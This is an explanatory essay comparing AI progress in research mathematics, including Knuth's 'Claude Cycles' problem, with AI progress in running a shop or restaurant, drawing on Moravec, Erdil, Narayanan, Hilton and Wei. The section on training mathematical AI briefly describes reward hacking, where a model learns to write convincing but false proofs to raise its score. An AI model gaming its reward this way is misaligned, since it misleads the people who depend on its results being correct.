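# Which will AI master first: elite mathematics or everyday management?

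## What is being compared, and what counts as success?

In March 2026 vatsachak, a pseudonymous commenter on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, wrote that "AI will win a fields medal before being able to manage a McDonald's." The Fields Medal is the best-known prize in mathematics. The International Mathematical Union awards it every four years to researchers under 40, and four people received it in July 2026, according to The Standard's *Fields medal awarded to four young mathematicians* (2026). Tens of thousands of people run a McDonald's competently. The prediction therefore compares one of the rarest achievements in one field with ordinary competence in another. The commenter gave no date for it and no rule for settling it, but claimed to have been saying it since December 2024 and admitted that readers would have to take this on trust.

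### What prompted the remark

The discussion, titled *Further human + AI + proof assistant work on Knuth's "Claude Cycles" problem*, concerned a puzzle about paths through a grid. The computer scientist Donald Knuth came across it while writing a future volume of *The Art of Computer Programming*, according to his paper *Claude's Cycles* (2026). The grid has m³ points, each labelled with three coordinates from 0 to m−1. Three arrows leave every point, one for each coordinate, and each arrow raises its coordinate by 1, with m−1 wrapping round to 0. Knuth wanted a general way to divide all the arrows into three closed tours, each visiting every point exactly once, for every m greater than 2. He had solved m = 3, and his friend Filip Stappers had found solutions by experiment for every m from 4 to 16.

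Stappers then gave the problem, in Knuth's wording, to Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 and told it to write up its progress after every program it ran. About an hour later, its 31st exploration produced a program that built valid tours for m = 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11. In this construction, the arrow that each tour takes from a point depends only on whether each of the first coordinate, the second coordinate and the sum of all three (again wrapping round at m) equals 0, m−1 or something else. Stappers tested the program for every odd m up to 101, and it worked each time. Knuth himself proved that the construction works for all odd m, and counted 760 constructions of the same type that do.

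Even values of m took longer, and Claude got stuck on them. Another friend of Knuth's, Ho Boon Suan, used OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex to obtain a construction for even m from 8 upwards. He then obtained a 14-page proof from GPT-5.4 Pro that he said he had not needed to edit.

vatsachak's explanation for such successes was that mathematics only seems difficult because people do it with a brain made for other things, like someone turning a screw with a hammer. (The thought is close to Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines find formal reasoning easy and perception and movement hard, the reverse of people.) Asked about the other half of the remark, the commenter listed what a manager has to do: deal coherently with customers, make common-sense judgements, schedule, and control quality. Others in the thread put the difficulty elsewhere. For slopinthebag it was that the job takes "multi-modal"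 intelligence, meaning sight, sound and speech as well as text. smokel thought the obstacle was mostly law. Later in the exchange vatsachak suggested that animals thrive in underspecified surroundings while AI systems do well in specific ones, and that mathematics is the most fully specified field there is.

These are hunches from strangers, and nobody in the exchange tested any of them on a restaurant. The hunches differ, so evidence for one need not support the others.

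### The basic terms

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. With further training, it can use that ability to answer questions, write code and work through problems. Claude and GPT are families of language models.

An AI agent is a language model that acts over many steps through tools such as email, a browser or a payment card. Claude worked as an agent on Knuth's problem because it wrote programs, ran them, read the output and chose what to try next.

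A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026), a test of AI systems on research mathematics, uses the word "harness" for code that calls publicly available models through an API (a connection that lets one program use another). Stappers' rule about progress notes did a small part of what a scaffold does, because the notes served as memory. Two teams can get quite different results from the same model if their scaffolds differ, so a score reflects both the model and its scaffold.

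A verifier is any procedure that decides reliably and with little effort whether an answer is correct. For a given m, a few lines of code can follow Knuth's three tours, count the points and confirm that no arrow occurs twice, but this verifies the tours only for that m. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a later, simpler construction for even m that had passed such checks up to m = 2000 but still lacked a rigorous proof for every even m.

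A formal proof is written in a language, such as Lean, that a computer can check line by line. Kim Morrison, a member of the Lean community, translated Knuth's proof for odd m into Lean within days. A successful check establishes that the result follows from the stated assumptions. It doesn't establish that the formal statement matches what mathematicians meant, that the result is new, or that it matters. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) calls for separate evidence for each of these. *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (2026) makes a similar distinction for research in general: a computer can run a candidate program or check a formal theorem, but assessing novelty and explanatory significance takes expert judgement.

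In reinforcement learning, a model makes attempts at a task, and training adjusts it towards those that score well. This requires scoring many attempts, so it is easiest where a verifier exists. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of FrontierMath, a collection of expert-level problems whose final answers are integers or formulas. Software can grade these answers, so developers can use such problems for reinforcement learning.

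### A scale for mathematics

Contest problems are the lowest level of elite mathematics. The setter knows that a solution of reasonable length exists and expects a strong student to find it within hours. Abouzaid and colleagues, eleven mathematicians who set AI systems questions from their own research, call contests an artificial domain that does not reflect how researchers work.

The next step up is research problems with known answers, such as the ten *First Proof* questions. Each came up naturally in the work of one of the eleven contributors, who had a proof of roughly five pages or less and had not put it online. Experts can therefore grade an answer against an existing proof, and the system can't simply look the answer up. Success on these questions has limited meaning, though, because most came from lemmas, which are intermediate results inside larger papers, and many would not have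 been important enough to publish alone.

The next step is the proof of an open problem that somebody has already stated. This step is wide, since it includes both Knuth's puzzle and the most famous unsolved questions in mathematics. A problem may be open because generations of mathematicians have failed to solve it or because hardly anyone has tried. In the thread, kelseyfrog proposed a strict standard, the Millennium Prize Problems, which are seven questions with a million-dollar prize for each, and pointed out that no model had yet solved one. raincole replied that almost no Fields medallists had either. Both are right about that standard. Elite mathematics, meaning mathematics at the level of leading researchers, begins somewhere among the harder problems of this step, but we can't tell where just by counting how many open problems have been solved.

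The fourth step is a publishable paper written unaided, a word that can be read more or less strictly. *The Agentic Researcher* (2026) defines its highest level of autonomy as one where a person brings the idea and outlines a plan, and the agent then runs the experiments by itself. The person still helps a good deal by steering, verifying correctness, confirming originality and deciding what merits publication. Under a stricter reading, the person only poses the question. The system has to find the approach and the proof, check the argument, relate it to earlier work and produce a text that a journal would accept.

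The text of a proof matters more than an outsider might expect. In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) describes five stages that a solution goes through. Someone has to generate the proof, verify it, explain it so that others can follow, get the community to digest and accept it, and work it into the standard theory of the field. A correct proof that nobody understands has completed only the first two stages.

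Choosing questions and building theory come at the top. Abouzaid and colleagues argue that most of the important parts of modern research lie in working out what the question is and developing a framework for answering it. Their example is Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture, a famous statement about three-dimensional shapes. Before Perelman could prove it, Thurston had to find a new way of thinking about geometric objects, and Hamilton had to invent a process that gradually changes their shape. *First Proof* deliberately leaves this work out and tests only the last and best-specified stage.

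The top step, theory building, is partly a different activity from the step below rather than a harder version of it. Tao calls theory building complementary to problem solving and at least as significant, so a system might conceivably do some of it before it could write a good paper alone. Success is also less clearly defined. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) considers one system that develops a separate "AI mathematics", which people might already know or find uninteresting, and another that starts from the foundations alone and has to rediscover what humans have found. Either system could be remarkable, but to support a comparison with the Fields Medal, mathematicians would have to come to use its theory.

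### A scale for management

Management gets harder the longer the work lasts, the more people it involves and the later mistakes come to light. Its difficulty can be divided into four steps, ranging from a task that any assistant could finish in a morning to the job mentioned in the remark.

| Step | Example | What makes it harder than the step before | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single errand | Ordering a spare part for a fryer | (starting point) | The right part arrives at the agreed price |
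| Organising an event | A public talk for fifty people | A fixed date, a budget, and people whose replies affect one another | The talk takes place, with an audience, within the budget |
| Running an unattended kiosk | Stocking and pricing a vending machine for several months | Repeated decisions whose effects show up weeks later | More money at the end than at the start, after all costs |
| Running premises with staff | A café or restaurant over a full year | Hiring, rotas, absences, complaints and inspections | A profit for the year after wages, rent and the cost of the AI system |

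Everyday management here means running an ordinary operation over weeks or months, and it includes both the kiosk and the staffed premises. Both are long-horizon tasks, meaning that success depends on many connected decisions and shows only after a long time. A full year matters for the staffed premises because it includes slow seasons, annual bills and the departure of at least some employees, all of which may be missing from a good opening month.

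A McDonald's is an odd example of the highest step. The chain supplies the menu, the suppliers, the equipment and detailed procedure manuals, so its manager has more precise instructions than the owner of an independent café. If AI systems struggle because tasks are vague, as vatsachak suggested, a McDonald's should be one of the easier restaurants for them to manage.

The manuals cannot reduce the number of things a manager must handle at once. In an older Hacker News thread about kitchen robots, iamleppert recalled fast-food management as far harder than a later job in senior software engineering. Making the food was a small part of the work. In this account, a manager keeps track of at least ten products and about ten other variables, such as labour, food cost and speed of service, usually while also working one of the stations, and does the inventory in quiet moments. This is one anonymous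 recollection, but it is more specific than anything in the thread that produced the remark.

### Software, people and physical work

iamleppert's account shows that "managing a McDonald's" bundles together kinds of work that AI systems may well learn at different times. Ordering stock, setting prices, drawing up rotas and answering suppliers all pass through software, and an AI agent can attempt them with no body at all. Managing people is something else. An employee who has stopped turning up on time, or a customer who insists the order was wrong, has to be understood and persuaded, often face to face. And then there is physical work, such as covering the grill when someone is ill or seeing to a blocked drain.

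A restaurant run by an AI system could fail at any of these, and each failure would mean something different. A robot dropping the fries, for example, is not evidence of how well the system sets prices. If a company puts an AI agent in charge of a shop and hires people for all the physical work, the shop's accounts provide a lot of evidence about managing through software, some about managing people and none about robots.

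The relevant contrast may be between short, self-contained tasks and sprawling ones, rather than between mathematics and management. vatsachak wrote that building something like the Linux operating system resembles managing a McDonald's more than it resembles a ten-page technical proof in algebra. Mathematics has sprawling tasks too, and they are among its hardest.

### A first success and a reliable one

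"AI can do research mathematics" is too vague to assess until someone fills in the details. Tao's template for the claim is that some AI tools, at some expense and with some human supervision, will accomplish some research-level tasks in some fields, with some success rate and at some level of quality. Versions of it range from weak ones that a single example would prove to strong ones that would change how the profession works. Tao also warns that much of the public evidence suffers from reporting bias, because people announce successes but not failures, and often leave out the number of attempts, the computing cost and the human help.

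Knuth's note records that Stappers had to restart Claude after random errors, that some search results were lost, and that he had to keep reminding it to document its progress. When he asked it to continue with even m, it eventually could no longer write and run its own test programs correctly. The session produced a real first success but gave little reason to expect the next attempt to go as well.

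A first success on any step means one documented case. Reliable success means the system succeeds on most fresh attempts, with nobody picking out the good ones afterwards. Affordable success means it succeeds reliably at a total cost, including supervision, below what a competent person would charge. How much of the work people did is worth recording separately, because a system can work entirely alone and still be wrong most of the time. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) likewise distinguishes autonomy from both capability and reliability.

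The gap between first success and reliable success matters much more for everyday management than for elite mathematics. If a model produces one correct proof in a hundred attempts, the theorem is proved, so even a first success is worth having. The failed attempts take computing time, and picking out the correct proof may take further work. A shop owner can't discard a model's bad weeks in the same way, so a model that manages the shop is useful to the owner only if its success is close to reliable.

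### Doing the job and holding the post

The remark may never literally come true, for reasons unrelated to ability. The Fields Medal goes to researchers under 40, a condition written with human careers in mind. The International Mathematical Union, which awards it, explicitly limits another of its prizes to "living, natural persons" (*Statutes for the Chern Medal Award*, 2007), which excludes machines. The Fields Medal is also awarded only every four years. The last round was in 2026, so the next is due in 2030, however good AI's mathematics is before then.

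Some of this does not depend on prize rules. Tao holds that authors and their tools cannot get other mathematicians to accept a result on their own, and he does not believe that publishing can do without human referees. An AI system could do first-rate work that nobody absorbs for years.

An AI managing the restaurant would also depend on the law and on workers' cooperation. smokel raised the legal issue and questioned whether people would take orders from a machine if their pay depended on it. jfim replied that gig workers already do something similar, since they can accept or decline a delivery but otherwise follow the app's instructions. That is a fair answer about obedience, but it is less helpful on who would answer to a health inspector or dismiss a cook.

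A fair comparison has to ignore whether an AI would be allowed to win the medal or hold the manager's job. Its mathematics counts as a success if the same work by a person under 40 would have been a serious candidate for the medal. Its management of the restaurant counts as a success if an owner, looking at the year's accounts and the state of the staff, would have kept a human manager who produced the same results. vatsachak argued similarly in reply to smokel that a language model would do the job of general manager badly even if the law allowed it.

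## Why might evolution make mathematics easier for machines than everyday skills?

vatsachak's comparison with a screw and a hammer restates an idea from the 1980s. The roboticist Hans Moravec gave the idea its best-known form in the 1988 book *Mind Children*, in passages that the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan quotes, and disputes, in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*. Computers could fairly easily match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, Moravec wrote, but giving them a one-year-old's perception and mobility was "difficult or impossible".

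The claim came out of work on robots. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) recalled that AI groups at MIT and Stanford attached television cameras and robot arms to their computers in the early 1970s. Programs for pure reasoning already worked about as well and as fast as first-year college students, but the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks on a table, and often failed completely. Two decades later, Carnegie Mellon, Moravec's university, had desk-sized machines that ranked with the world's top 100 chess players. A person had to type in the moves, and a machine that could find and move ordinary chess pieces was still complex and unreliable.

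Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. For hundreds of millions of years, our ancestors' survival depended on seeing and moving, so natural selection improved the parts of the brain that do both. Abstract thought is "a new trick", perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and people are still bad at it. They don't notice because, until recently, they could compare themselves only with each other. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) makes the same point about chess: Magnus Carlsen plays far better than most people, but humans in general are poor players, and playing much better than they do is not computationally difficult. If mathematics is like chess in this respect, the rarity of Fields medallists reflects the spread of human ability and is little evidence of how hard the work is for a machine.

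In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) pictured human competence as a landscape that computers slowly flood. Arithmetic lies in the lowlands, theorem proving and chess in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. Moravec didn't include management, but dealing with people is a large part of management.

### The brain as a trained network

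A skill's evolutionary age can't fully explain how hard it is for machines. In *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, Ege Erdil (2024) pointed out that basic communication is also an old skill, yet computers exchange information much faster than people do. Erdil, a former researcher at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, offered a more detailed version of the evolutionary argument and called it speculative.

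The argument starts with the brain's computing power. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between its nerve cells, and each fires between 1 and 100 times a second. Erdil counts each firing as roughly one arithmetic operation, which gives 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ operations a second for the whole brain, about as many as one H100, a chip that AI companies use. Moravec had earlier reached 10¹⁴ with a different method, estimating that a computer needs a billion instructions a second to match the retina and that the brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. His 1991 estimate was ten times lower, so these numbers are rough.

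By about the age of 30, a person has lived for a billion seconds. If the brain performs 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ operations per second, it has performed 10²³ to 10²⁵ operations by then. In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Erdil (2025) treats this total as the computation needed to train the brain, and noted that the largest AI training runs had passed 10²⁴ operations about two years earlier.

Evolution might have done most of the brain's training in advance, but the genome is far too small to contain the results. Training an artificial neural network adjusts its weights, the numbers that set the strength of each connection. If each synapse holds one byte of such information, the brain stores about 100 terabytes (TB). The genome has 3 billion base pairs, each of which is one of four possibilities and so takes 2 bits, for a total of 750 megabytes (MB). Erdil gives the same number of base pairs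 but wrongly converts it to 400 MB.

The argument doesn't depend on this figure. With 400 MB the synapses would hold 250,000 times as much information as the genome, and with 750 MB they hold about 130,000 times as much. Even at one bit per synapse the ratio would be about 17,000. (Erdil also mentions that a human genome compresses to 4 MB. That works only because human genomes are so alike that one can leave out the shared part, so it is no measure of the information available for building a brain.)

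The genome therefore can't list the weights one by one. It can specify the brain's general architecture, how it learns and some basic instincts, but experience has to supply the rest. Erdil describes evolution as a search for a good way to design and train a network, with each person's brain then doing its own training. A short description can still produce a lot of detail if the pattern is regular, so more may be inborn than the ratio suggests.

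To compare this network with AI, Erdil attributes any difference in performance between two systems to computing power, data or algorithms. By 2024 the leading AI systems had at least as much computing power as the brain and much more data. If their algorithms had been as good as the brain's, they would have been superhuman. They weren't, so the brain must have better algorithms for some tasks. The brain's algorithms aren't better for all tasks, since many language models can read 50,000 words in ten seconds and then answer complex questions about them fairly accurately.

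The claim about data is the weakest part of this argument, because it is plainly true of text but doubtful for bodily skills. *Ripples and Puddles* (Moravec, 2000) estimates that human eyes and ears take in megabytes of raw data per second, which adds up to something like a million gigabytes or more by the age of 30. A child also learns which of its own movements went with which sights and sounds, and ordinary video doesn't record that. Robots may therefore lag partly because they lack suitable data, regardless of how evolution shaped human movement.

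### Which skills evolution should have improved most

Erdil expects the brain's algorithms to be best at old skills, which natural selection has had time to improve, if doing them better brought a large advantage in survival and reproduction. Perception and movement meet both conditions. Communication is old, but Erdil thinks selection for it was weak until human culture took off, because a good communicator gains little when everyone else is bad at it. General reasoning is too new for selection to have improved it much. Machines should therefore catch up earlier on skills that evolution has improved little, and earlier still where they can train on far more data than a person sees in a lifetime.

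Erdil admits that the first condition assumes there were better designs left to find. If natural selection reached the best possible design for vision early on, the millions of years that followed added nothing. Poor AI performance on some old skills is evidence against this, but Erdil doesn't regard it as decisive.

Reasoning may also be old enough for evolution to have improved it substantially. To show how slow selection is, Erdil cites antibiotic resistance in laboratory bacteria, which can take hundreds of generations to become common. At 25 years per generation, Moravec's 100,000 years amount to 4,000 human generations. Reasoning is surely more complicated than drug resistance, and human populations are much smaller than bacterial ones, but it's hard to be confident that selection changed reasoning little in that time. Dominic Coey, in *On Jaggedness* (2026), finds it plausible that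 ancestral conditions did favour scientific reasoning, including judgement and intuition about which research is promising. If so, human mathematicians have a better algorithm than Erdil assumes.

### The variance rule

Nobody can observe how strongly selection acted on a skill in the past, so Erdil suggests looking at how much people differ now. Strong selection over a long time should leave nearly everyone close to the best available design. Genes don't make one person's metabolism ten times as efficient as another's, but Erdil thinks they could easily make one person ten times as productive in mathematical research. People then mistake wide differences in ability for difficulty. They think chess is hard because champions are so much better than they are, and moving their muscles is easy because everybody can do it.

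This implies that the wider the gap between the median person and the best after equal training, the earlier AI should automate the task. Erdil calls the gap one forecasting signal among many and has no measurements of it for any occupation.

On the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site that hosts a copy of Erdil's essay, a reader named Stuart objected that hardly anyone could reach the level of an Olympic gymnast or a professional basketball player with any amount of training. The reply was that people have walked and run for a very long time, but have not done most of what gymnastics and basketball involve for nearly as long. The fastest marathon takes about 2 hours, and an ordinary 30-year-old can walk the distance in about 9, or 4.5 times as long. But a chess champion will still beat an ordinary player who has 4.5 times as much thinking time.

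The calculation is ingenious, but it compares a ratio of times with the result of a game, and the two gaps have no common unit. The reply also excludes gymnastics because the skill is recent. In that case the argument depends on the age of the skill, and the size of the gap adds little.

The table applies Erdil's reasoning, subject to those doubts, to four kinds of work. Erdil discusses mathematics, senior management and plumbing. The row on shop supervision extends the argument.

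| Work | Gap between typical and best | Age of the skills | Other factors | Expected automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research mathematics | Large, by anecdote | New | Good data is scarce, but people and software can produce more | Early |
| Senior management | Very large, in Erdil's opinion | New at this scale | Very little data; social and legal reasons to keep people in the posts | Early for substantial parts that managers can do remotely |
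| Shop supervision | Unknown | New for accounts and stock, old for dealing with people and lifting boxes | Data depends on what each shop records | Different for each part |
| Plumbing | Unknown for the trade, small for basic movement | Old | High demands on dexterity and perception | Late |

Plumbing is a difficult case for the rule that a wide gap between the best and typical workers suggests early automation. An excellent plumber may well be much better than a typical one, but Erdil expects plumbing to be automated late because it takes dexterity, so the forecast relies on the age of the underlying skill. We don't know how wide the gap is for shop supervision. Even if competence is common, the best supervisors may be far better than the rest.

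Erdil thinks that people are particularly bad at running large organisations and that the gap between typical and best is wider in management than in software engineering. By the variance rule alone, senior management should therefore come before software engineering. Erdil instead expects AI to make managers much more productive while people keep the posts, because of scarce data, law and social acceptance. None of these reasons is evolutionary, so Erdil's evolutionary argument by itself gives no reason to expect management to lag behind mathematics.

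*A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (Schaal, 2025) later applied the argument to the whole economy, and its results support this reading. Three language models scored more than 19,000 tasks from American jobs on four factors. Three of these factors come from Erdil: the spread in human performance, the amount of data and the brain's algorithmic advantage. The fourth, for which Schaal cites the economist David Autor, is the need for know-how that people can't put into words. With the factors weighted equally, management was among the job categories most exposed to automation, along with science and engineering. Maintenance, agriculture and construction were the least exposed. The most exposed single occupations included online merchants and logistics analysts, whose work is close to the software side of running a shop.

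Language models assigned all these scores, and Schaal did not test whether AI can do the tasks. Schaal also suspects that examples in the instructions influenced some scores. The index helps show what premises like Erdil's imply, but it is not evidence that they are true.

### Does social skill count as old?

Erdil's list concerns high-level management, but a shop supervisor spends more of the day with people. The supervisor has to work out whether a supplier is bluffing or why a reliable employee has started arriving late. If evolution improved these abilities over a long period, the argument might still imply that AI will master everyday management later than elite mathematics.

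Moravec dated human social instincts to several million years of life in the wild, which makes them much younger than perception and movement but many times older than abstract reasoning. If older skills are harder for machines, people skills should be harder than theorem proving and easier than plumbing. The picture of the flooded landscape suggests they are harder than that, since it puts social interaction on the peaks next to locomotion.

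Erdil's second condition is harder to apply. The remark about communication suggests weak selection, because speaking clearly is of little use among people who can't follow. But other social abilities, such as spotting a cheat or guessing a rival's next move, are useful even if nobody else has them, and perhaps more useful then. These abilities could easily have faced strong selection for a long time.

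Coey's reading of recent progress counts against the evolutionary argument. Coey says AI has steadily been matching or overtaking people at recognising faces, producing language, social cognition and theory of mind (working out what others believe and want), all of which our ancestral environment rewarded. The essay gives no figures, and a test of social reasoning on paper is easier than calming an angry customer. Still, machines have evidently made progress on skills with a long history of selection. Coey also thinks an AI could one day reproduce Einstein's 1905 discoveries from what was known in 1904 and still be worse than the best human at selling software to companies. Putting physics before sales resembles vatsachak's order, though Coey doesn't derive it from evolution.

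Selection for social skill could at most explain an AI agent's failures with people, such as losing money by misjudging a member of staff. It would not explain why an agent loses money by ordering too much stock or selling below cost. Ordering, pricing and drawing up rotas are closer to bookkeeping, which Moravec described as a narrow and unnatural use of older abilities, and he noted that computers had already replaced record clerks.

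### Is there a pattern to explain?

The argument so far depends on the assumption that machines tend to be good at what people are bad at. Narayanan objects that nobody has tested this. A test would need a fair sample of tasks and a measure of how hard each one is for people and for AI. Researchers have instead collected cases that interested them.

Two of the four combinations are missing from that collection. Many tasks are easy for both people and machines, such as playing tic-tac-toe or telling how bright an image is, and nobody writes papers about them. Many others seem hard for both, such as predicting stock prices or future hit songs, and serious researchers mostly avoid them because they can't make progress. The remaining tasks are easy for one and hard for the other. If 100 tasks were split evenly among the four groups, human and machine difficulty would be unrelated, but removing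 the 50 tasks on which people and machines agree would leave 50 that show a perfect inverse relation.

Memory has a similar effect. People judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. A computer that beats a grandmaster but can't pick up the pieces is easier to remember than one that adds single digits correctly or fails to forecast a war, because those results are expected. Even if researchers studied a fair sample of tasks, people would probably remember the surprising ones.

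These two criticisms refute the popular slogan that whatever is hard for people is easy for machines. They weaken Erdil's position much less. Erdil claims only that difficulty for people is at best weakly correlated with difficulty for AI, and also rejects the idea that the two are unrelated. A fair sample might show such a weak correlation. But given these criticisms, Erdil has to explain a few particular contrasts, such as the one between language and movement, and can't count the number of well-known examples as support.

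The comparison between winning a Fields Medal and managing a McDonald's has the same problem, since people repeat it because it is surprising. If it turned out to be right, it would add one more case to the part of the sample that everybody already looks at, and we would learn little about tasks in general.

### Reasoning may rest on older abilities

Narayanan also doubts the evolutionary explanation. When Moravec called reasoning easy for machines, he was thinking of programs like STRIPS, a 1970s system that used fixed rules to work out how to stack blocks. Such programs do well in a closed domain with a full set of rules, like chess, but soon fail outside it. Reasoning about open-ended matters takes common sense, which believers in the paradox usually count as hard for machines. Narayanan suspects there may be no separate skill of abstract reasoning for a machine to learn without everything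 that animal brains learned before it.

Moravec had granted much of this. *Mind Children* describes reasoning as "the thinnest veneer of human thought", which works only because much older knowledge supports it. It also says that conscious thought is enough for a novice, while a master draws on the old, specialised parts of the brain. *Ripples and Puddles* gives the example of geometry, where our deep ability to see lines, shapes and symmetries guides the proofs. This makes it harder to apply Moravec's argument to elite mathematics, because the leading researchers are the masters and may rely on old abilities more than anyone.

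A machine might not have to work the same way, however. Moravec noted that very large searches can sometimes replace these deep processes, and that a 1963 program used search and coordinate arithmetic to do geometry as well as a fairly good human. Recent papers disagree about how much of human cognition a machine can do without. *The Philosophical Foundations of Growing AI Like A Child* (2025) suggests that language models reason unreliably because they never acquired the simple abilities that children learn first, but adds that this explanation holds only if the models share some basic features with the human mind. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) argues that a system can be intelligent without any physical intuition.

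Claude's construction for Knuth's puzzle is some evidence for the second view, because it was new mathematics from a system without a body. Claude may have picked up some human intuitions from text written by people with bodies, but if so, it acquired them without hundreds of millions of years of evolution. This objection now looks weaker than it did, at least for mathematics.

Narayanan suggests that the real limits on machine reasoning may be a lack of verifiers and a lack of knowledge about the world. The lack of knowledge is still a serious problem for management. A theorem comes with its assumptions written down, whereas a manager has to supply most of them from common sense. If machines are short of common sense, they should be worse at running a shop than at proving theorems. Narayanan's distinction between closed and open domains therefore leads to much the same order as the evolutionary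 argument, mathematics before management, without relying on biology.

### The case of computer vision

Vision used to be a standard example of the paradox. Around 2012 and 2013, deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, made AI far better at recognising objects. Narayanan points out that researchers had most of the scientific ideas in the 1980s, before *Mind Children* appeared, but they weren't yet using graphics chips to run the networks. Narayanan warns that robotics could also improve quickly after seeming out of reach.

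The speed of progress in machine vision is consistent with Moravec's theory. He claimed that seeing takes an enormous amount of computation, not that machines would be unable to do it. In 1998 he complained that AI programs had run on roughly the same computing power from 1960 to 1990, so he would have expected rapid progress once researchers got faster chips.

The order in which machines acquired skills is a bigger problem for the evolutionary argument. Seeing is hundreds of millions of years old, and machines made their major advance in object recognition around 2012. Language is far younger, but ChatGPT appeared only in November 2022. Claude's contribution to Knuth's problem came in 2026. If the age of a skill determined when machines acquired it, this order would be reversed. Erdil correctly observes that fluent chatbots arrived before autonomous robots, but object recognition arrived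 before both.

A defender of the theory can reply that labelling objects in photographs is only a small part of seeing, or point to earlier successes in mathematics. In 1996, as Moravec reported, a program called EQP ran for five weeks and proved a conjecture in Boolean algebra that had defeated mathematicians for sixty years. But then the order depends on which milestones are chosen, and a defender can always choose ones that fit the theory. A better reply is that data and computing power can make up for a worse algorithm, which Erdil's version allows. Evolutionary age is then one influence among several and can't settle the order alone.

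The argument still fits physical work best. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) argues that Moravec's pattern survives in a new form, with AI passing medical licensing exams while the most capable robot in a typical household is a vacuum cleaner that regularly needs human help. This is a reason to expect that the person who covers the grill will be harder to replace than the one who orders the buns. But before 2012, people could have cited object recognition just as confidently as a skill that was hard to automate, and AI has since become good at it.

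## Does the ease of checking answers explain the order better?

A computer can check answers in object recognition, as it can in chess and theorem proving. Researchers trained vision systems on photographs that people had labelled, so software could immediately compare each guess with the right label. Nobody can check a shop manager's decisions that way. Perhaps machines learn fastest where answers are easy to check, however long people have had the skill.

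Jacob Hilton, who works on the theory of AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), applies this idea to mathematics in *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation*. Hilton finds it plausible that AI will for some years be vastly superhuman at mathematics but still worse than people at most white-collar jobs. A vastly superhuman system, in Hilton's sense, would take a problem and return a formal proof or disproof within a couple of hours, as long as a human mathematician could have found an informal one in about ten years.

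### Why mathematics suits training

People can design mathematical problems to have a single correct answer, and a formal proof is either valid or invalid. Hilton notes that researchers needed relatively little work to produce superhuman AI in other fields where software could score attempts automatically, such as board games and video games. A model also has to come across good moves before training can reinforce them, and it needs practice problems that get harder in small steps. But Hilton thinks these obstacles have usually been easier to overcome than a lack of automatic scoring.

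A fixed collection of human solutions can't make a model superhuman, because training a superhuman model requires checking solutions that no person could have written. Hilton thinks two further ingredients would be enough, given sufficient scale. One is automatic problem generation. The problems must cover the mathematics that people care about and get gradually harder. Current models may already be able to generate such problems with careful prompting or some extra training.

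The other is reliable translation from informal to formal mathematics. Mathematicians write in a mix of prose and symbols that Lean can't check. If a model's score depended on whether its prose looked convincing, training might teach it to write convincing but false proofs. Developers call it reward hacking when a model raises its score without doing the task better. Working only in formal language would avoid this problem but lose mathematicians' sense of which questions are interesting. Hilton considers the translation basically a coding problem, laborious for people and well suited to AI.

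Feedback in business is slower, more expensive and vaguer than in mathematics. Hilton calls AI's ability to manage a small business "relatively unimpressive" next to its progress in mathematics, and puts programming close to mathematics because much of it is easy to test. If a task is valuable enough, companies will eventually pay to collect feedback over long periods. But they may need several years to build the infrastructure for that, whereas most of the infrastructure for mathematics already exists. This explanation predicts a delay in ordering and pricing as well as in dealing with people, while Erdil's evolutionary argument gives no reason to expect a delay in ordering and pricing.

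Hilton leaves aside the possibility that AI speeds up AI research itself. A commenter replied that this possibility may matter a lot. If AI became superhuman at everything that is easy to check, it could do much of the engineering in AI research, and AI might then master other kinds of work sooner.

### Five conditions for easy checking

The AI researcher Jason Wei states the general idea as a law in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*: the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. Wei lists five conditions, which the table applies to a proof and to a shop's policy for ordering stock.

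| Condition | Formal proof | Ordering policy in a real shop |
|---|---|---|
| People agree on what a good answer is | Yes, once they agree on the formal statement | Largely, if the owner cares only about profit |
| Checking takes seconds | Seconds or minutes | Weeks or months |
| It is possible to check many answers at once | Yes, with enough computers | Only with many shops |
| The score closely follows quality | Yes | Weakly, since weather and competitors also affect profit |
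| The score ranks answers from better to worse | No, a proof passes or fails | Yes, in money |

The shop does better than the proof on the last condition, because profit can distinguish a good policy from a slightly better one, while an almost correct proof scores zero. Wei suggests averaging pass-or-fail results over many examples. The shop's goal is also fairly clear. The table suggests that, at least for ordering, delay and noise are larger problems than the underspecified surroundings vatsachak blamed for AI's trouble with management.

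The evidence for calling this a law is weak. Wei observes that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved them so far. But he also says that benchmarks failing his first four conditions for easy verification would struggle to become popular. Popular benchmarks therefore include few tasks that are hard to check, so they can't show that AI improves more slowly on those tasks. Narayanan found the same fault in the evidence for Moravec's paradox.

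### What a verifier is worth

A verifier can help a lot when a model can make many attempts. As an invented example, suppose a model has a 1% chance of proving a theorem on each independent attempt, and a verifier recognises any correct proof. Over 500 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99.3%.

If an agent running a shop makes each decision correctly with a probability of 99%, and has to make 500 decisions in a row without retrying any, its chance of getting them all right is also 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. The model almost certainly proves the theorem, even though it is wrong 99% of the time, because it can retry. A commenter on Hilton's essay gave "no harm, just retry" as the advantage of mathematics.

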